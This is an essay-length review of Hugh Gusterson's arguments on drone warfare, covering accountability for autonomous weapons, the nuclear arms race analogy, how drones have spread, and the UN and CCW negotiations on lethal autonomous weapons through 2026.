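As a remedy, Gusterson proposes (p. 155) that a treaty keeping a human in the loop also require states to archive all drone video and the discussions that lead to strikes. If a strike killed civilians, an international court could search these records for evidence of criminal negligence or other guilt.

Much of the archive already exists. Gusterson cites an estimate of a thousand hours of video a day, more than the Air Force's 5,000 analysts could review. A court would need only the few hours around a disputed strike, but it would need the right to see them. *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, in Stars and Stripes, says that after the Uruzgan attack the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, even though Predator video showed women and children at the scene. The American Civil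 Liberties Union had to go to court to get the investigation file. When Gregory wrote his essay, the military had still not released the drone's video or the full record of the typed chat.

A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten members of one family, The New York Times found. The United States said the strike had prevented a bombing, but witnesses soon disputed this. The newspaper later obtained the drone video, which shows what happened, according to NPR's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022). Under Gusterson's treaty, a court could have demanded the video without waiting for a newspaper to obtain it.

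Gusterson doesn't explain how the archive depends on a human in the loop, but the connection is fairly easy to infer. To find negligence, a court has to learn what somebody knew and whether they ignored it. The Uruzgan transcript is useful because it records people arguing about whether they were looking at children. An autonomous weapon would leave no such argument about the people it killed. It might store its camera images and the score it gave each target, and experts could perhaps work out why it fired. But software cannot be negligent, so the court would have to ask whether the people who designed, tested and launched the weapon should have foreseen the deaths.

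### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, one of ICRAC's founders, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a killing that an autonomous weapon chose. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they can't predict everything that a machine will do once it learns and chooses for itself. The officer who sent it out did not pick the target and could not control the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

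Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander remains responsible. An officer who knows how a weapon will behave is responsible for what it does, and one who launches it without knowing is reckless. This argument addresses much of Sparrow's concern, but not the case where an officer carefully uses a well-tested weapon and a freak error causes it to kill the wrong person.

However, war already includes deaths for which nobody is to blame. Gusterson judged that the crew was not at fault when an old man walked into view after Martin had fired at the mortar carrier in Sadr City. If he is right, Sparrow's condition may be too strict. Still, Martin could explain which man he was aiming at and why, and an investigator could check his answer, whereas an officer who had launched an autonomous weapon hours earlier could explain only why he trusted it.

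Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who called lethal autonomy inevitable, replies differently, arguing that machines may eventually make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin also hopes that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the human tendency to fit new information into a story already believed. That tendency is very close to remote narrativization, and it fits the Predator crew over Uruzgan well. If autonomous weapons did kill far fewer civilians, it would be hard to justify accepting more civilian deaths just so that there was someone to blame.

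But officials also promised that piloted drones would spare civilians. A classified study by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses reportedly found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by crewed jets. Gusterson says the study's methods are hard to judge because it is secret. Arkin's claim would be just as hard to check if governments kept records of autonomous strikes secret.

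## Can an arms race in autonomous drones be prevented, and by what rules?

Gusterson thinks the United States faced the same choice in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and chose wrongly. It could either negotiate limits or enjoy its advantage while it lasted.

### The nuclear analogy

After Hiroshima, the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard and the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal tried to put nuclear weapons under international control. Their opponents in the Truman administration outmanoeuvred them. American intelligence officials thought the Soviet Union was many years from building a bomb, but it had one by 1949. The monopoly had lasted four years, and American cities now faced total destruction.

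Gusterson agrees with McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who in his book *Danger and Survival* regrets two missed chances to avoid the nuclear arms race. One was the failure to agree on international control. The other was most likely the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. According to History News Network, the United States had about 170 atomic bombs after the Soviet test, and Washington debated whether to rush to build a far more powerful weapon. Scientific advisers led by Oppenheimer recommended against it, but President Truman went ahead in January 1950.

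If that is the second decision, the autonomous drone corresponds to the hydrogen bomb. International control was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, while restraint over the hydrogen bomb might have stopped the countries that already had them from building a worse one. Gusterson expects drones to spread and to be developed into worse weapons, and he also expects drone attacks on Americans. He adds that if Russia or China goes outside the law and uses drones to kill people it calls terrorists, the United States will "hardly be in a position to condemn them". A commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus said that people often overlook this point.

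In the analogy with the nuclear arms race, the United States gets most of the blame, which is only partly fair. It proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations in 1946, but wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. American restraint might not have been enough to prevent that arms race, and might not be enough to prevent one in autonomous drones.

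A bigger problem is that drones are cheap and easy to copy. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large plants that inspectors can watch. Eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Drones need no ingredient that is so hard to obtain. In 2012, Oppenheimer's biographer Kai Bird called the technology "boy scout stuff" and warned that the United States was setting a dangerous precedent (Reynolds 2012, *Kai Bird*). Gusterson argues that terrorists will get drones because they are often made from off-the-shelf parts. For the same reason, the United States had much less power to stop drones from spreading than it had with the bomb.

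The United States never had much of a monopoly on drones. Gusterson's book describes how Israel used them in the 1973 war to draw Egyptian fire and locate the missile batteries, which it then bombed with crewed aircraft. The Predator's designer, Abraham Karem, had come to the United States from Israel.

### How his forecasts turned out

In 2013, Gusterson counted the United States, Britain and Israel as the three countries that had used armed drones. He missed Iran, which used primitive drones to fire rocket-propelled grenades at Iraqi troops in the 1980s, as his book notes on page 11.

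In the book's bad future, Pakistan, Nigeria and Turkey use drones against rebels at home. Pakistan carried out its first strike in September 2015, while the book was in production, and Nigeria and Turkey followed in 2016. Iraq, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Russia and Ukraine have also used armed drones, bringing the total to at least thirteen countries. The true number is higher, but no official body keeps a count. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, mentions drones in the conflicts in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon and Iran, and in civil wars in Africa.

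Gusterson was right that drones would spread, but he didn't foresee how many there would be. The American Predator and Reaper fleets numbered in the hundreds. In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could make four million drones a year. Most of these are small, and many crash into their targets and explode.

These small drones also contradict Gusterson's claim, on pages 148 and 149 of the book, that drones work only against countries that can't shoot down a slow aircraft and depend on communications that only the most advanced societies have. This still describes the Reaper well, which even the Houthi movement in Yemen has shot down. But a small drone needs only a radio or a spool of cable for communications, and it costs so little that an army can afford to lose most of the ones it launches. Ukraine has used small drones for years against Russia, one of the most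 heavily armed states in the world.

Gusterson concludes from the Reaper's weaknesses that the drone is "an inherently colonialist technology". This is hard to reconcile with his own warning against drone essentialism, or with Ukraine's use of drones to resist an invasion by a larger neighbour.

The strike on Zaporizhzhia suggests that his forecast of smarter drones has partly come true. Activists say that armies have used drones that choose their own targets in a few places but not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). He also pictured blowback, with terrorists flying bombs into American skyscrapers, shopping malls and airliners. Drones already threaten American soldiers abroad. In January 2024, one launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three at a base in Jordan.

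### Why he would not ban armed drones

Some activists wanted to ban military drones in the way that many states had banned landmines and cluster bombs. Gusterson calls this "impractical and even undesirable", since a drone that can kill somebody can also check whether a country is keeping to an arms control treaty. The UN Secretary-General at the time, Ban Ki-moon, suggested a narrower treaty that would allow surveillance drones and ban armed ones. On pages 156 and 157, Gusterson gives three reasons against that too:

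1. The line between the two kinds is unclear. A drone may carry no missile but point a laser at a target so that a crewed aircraft can destroy it.
2. It makes no sense to ban an aircraft because its pilot sits somewhere else. What matters is "the effects of the weapon, not the location of its operator".
3. Drones can in principle spare more civilians, because they can watch a target for a long time and several command centres can see the video before anyone fires. If states banned them, an army could still attack Afghans with jets, helicopters and artillery, which he calls "perverse".

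The third reason is the weakest, because Larry Lewis's classified study reportedly found that jets in Afghanistan were less likely than drones to kill civilians. A drone's camera may let its crew be more careful, but the evidence that crews were more careful is poor.

Gusterson would instead ban drone strikes outside legally recognised war zones, in line with his objection to pure drone warfare. Britain followed a rule of this kind for years. Until September 2015, it used drones to attack targets in Afghanistan but refused to join the American strikes in other countries.

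The obvious objection is that insurgents don't stay inside war zones. General David Deptula, whom Gusterson quotes in chapter 5, called the idea of a defined battle area anachronistic because the enemy "isn't limited to lines on a map". But Ben Emmerson, a UN human rights expert, said that a state can be at war only with an organised group, which at a minimum has a common command, plans operations jointly and cooperates to get weapons. He doubted that the scattered groups using al-Qaeda's name met this standard. Philip Alston, another UN expert, said that some targets were just a few individuals who took "inspiration" from al-Qaeda. If such people are criminals, the state should try to arrest them.

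This gives the rule a clearer basis than a line on a map. But Gusterson also argues (pp. 143–144) that war was already losing its boundaries before the first Predator strike, as armies, militias and drug cartels merged. The rule he wants depends on recognising a war, which he thinks is getting harder to do.

The rule would not limit autonomous weapons in Ukraine, where two organised armies are fighting what is clearly a war, so Gusterson needs his other proposal to address their use there.

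### The human-in-the-loop treaty

Gusterson cites the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) on the treaty that would keep a human in the loop. In 2013, ICRAC published a call from more than 270 scientists and engineers, who said that nobody should delegate decisions about violent force to machines.

This seems to contradict his second reason for not banning armed drones. If only a weapon's effects matter, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program decides to fire. Part of the answer is that a drone flown from Nevada still has a pilot, while an autonomous weapon has none. Someone can consistently care whether a person makes the decision without caring where that person sits.

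His third reason makes the treaty harder to defend. If it is perverse to ban piloted drones when they spare civilians, it would seem just as perverse to ban autonomous weapons if they spared even more. He needs a reason for the treaty that holds even when the machine is more accurate. One is that a court could hold a person responsible, which fits his plan for court review of strike records. He suggests another in his column when he asks whether the world will be better off once several countries have such machines. A weapon that kills fewer bystanders per strike could still do more harm if it made strikes more common or helped more governments and gangs to carry them out. He doesn't develop either argument, but the second is consistent with his principle that effects are what matter, as long as he counts the effects of everyone having the weapon.

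The treaty also faces the problem he raises in his first reason, that it is hard to say which weapons count as autonomous. A drone could find a target by itself and wait for someone to press a key, and that person might give each target no more thought than Lavender's users did. Checking compliance would be harder still. A landmine is recognizable by sight, but a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which an army could change on the day a war began. The archive he wants would help a little, because a state would have to produce a record of who approved each strike.

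### The landmine route

Gusterson expects little help from the US government. He points out that Barack Obama had taught constitutional law, opposed the Iraq war and ended the CIA's torture programme, yet relied on drone strikes. Gusterson thinks later presidents are unlikely to give them up if Obama would not. He adds that Congress and the courts had in effect given the president "a blank check".

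On pages 158 and 159, Gusterson discusses how US drone killings outside war zones could be ended. Campaigners and sympathetic states could write a treaty together, as they did with landmines and cluster bombs, although the United States signed neither of those treaties. The World Court could rule against the strikes, or a court in another country could order the arrest of an American official. The United States might also stop for its own reasons, as it stopped sending suspects to Guantánamo once officials feared prosecution and saw how little useful intelligence they were getting. Gusterson doesn't say how states would agree on the human-in-the-loop treaty, but a joint effort by campaigners and sympathetic states is the natural route to try.

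Both of those treaties followed failed talks in Geneva. In 1996, states agreed on landmine restrictions under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but many governments thought the rules too weak. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in December 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster bombs after CCW members failed to act on them in 2006.

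### The Geneva talks

Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons have now reached a similar point. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), an alliance of campaign groups. That November, the CCW's members told a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase meant the result need not be a treaty.

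The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations (2026) meeting transcript. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states supporting the text as a basis for negotiations had grown from 42 to more than 70 in a year. The campaign group Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

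Votes in New York show much wider support, although they bind nobody:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The three opponents in 2024 were Russia, Belarus and North Korea, according to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the 2025 vote. A year later, 163 states backed another resolution, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But these resolutions don't ban autonomous weapons. The 2025 text asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", and Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that it didn't call for negotiations to start.

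The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 had to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. A group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. Most states at the conference supported negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block them.

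*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states weakened the proposal. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, so his account is partisan, but it is also the most detailed. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday, all the main parts of the proposal were in brackets, which showed that states disagreed about them. On Friday, the binding protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

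States now have until 2028 to work out a possible agreement. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. Even that seems too optimistic, because Russia and the United States can still veto anything binding. Gusterson was right to expect little American help, but he didn't predict that Russia would be the most stubborn opponent.

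The treaty Gusterson describes would require a person to approve each killing. Even if supporters of a treaty had won, they might not have got that requirement, because many of them want a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Depending on the details, an army could still let a weapon choose its targets within a limited area and time.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

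American policy doesn't require a human in the loop either. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment when launching a weapon, without approving each target. The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. The United States largely wants each country to set its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny.

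The United States has also become more hostile to international rules. In 2024, it voted for a UN resolution on AI in the military. In 2025, it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, and warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

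The Pentagon has resisted limits from its suppliers as well. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked for assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The dispute shows that the government wanted to keep the option of using Claude in autonomous weapons, or at least didn't want a company to rule it out, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to do so.

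Yet in the same month as the Geneva conference, the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks contained that agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent's version sounds close to what Gusterson wants, but without a written agreement, neither government has to say whether "involved" means that a person approves each strike or merely that a general ordered the attack.

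### A treaty without the big armies

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as states did to ban landmines. They could adopt a treaty by majority vote, without Russia and the United States.

The landmine ban suggests that a treaty can do some good even if a major military power doesn't sign it. The United States never signed, but American forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. Autonomous drones may be harder to ban, however. Most armies could manage without mines, and campaigners could point to thousands of people who had lost legs to them in countries at peace. Autonomous drones have few known victims so far, and they help armies in Ukraine get past jamming.

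The landmine treaty has also begun to lose members. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Those countries would have strong reasons to want autonomous drones if Russia had them.
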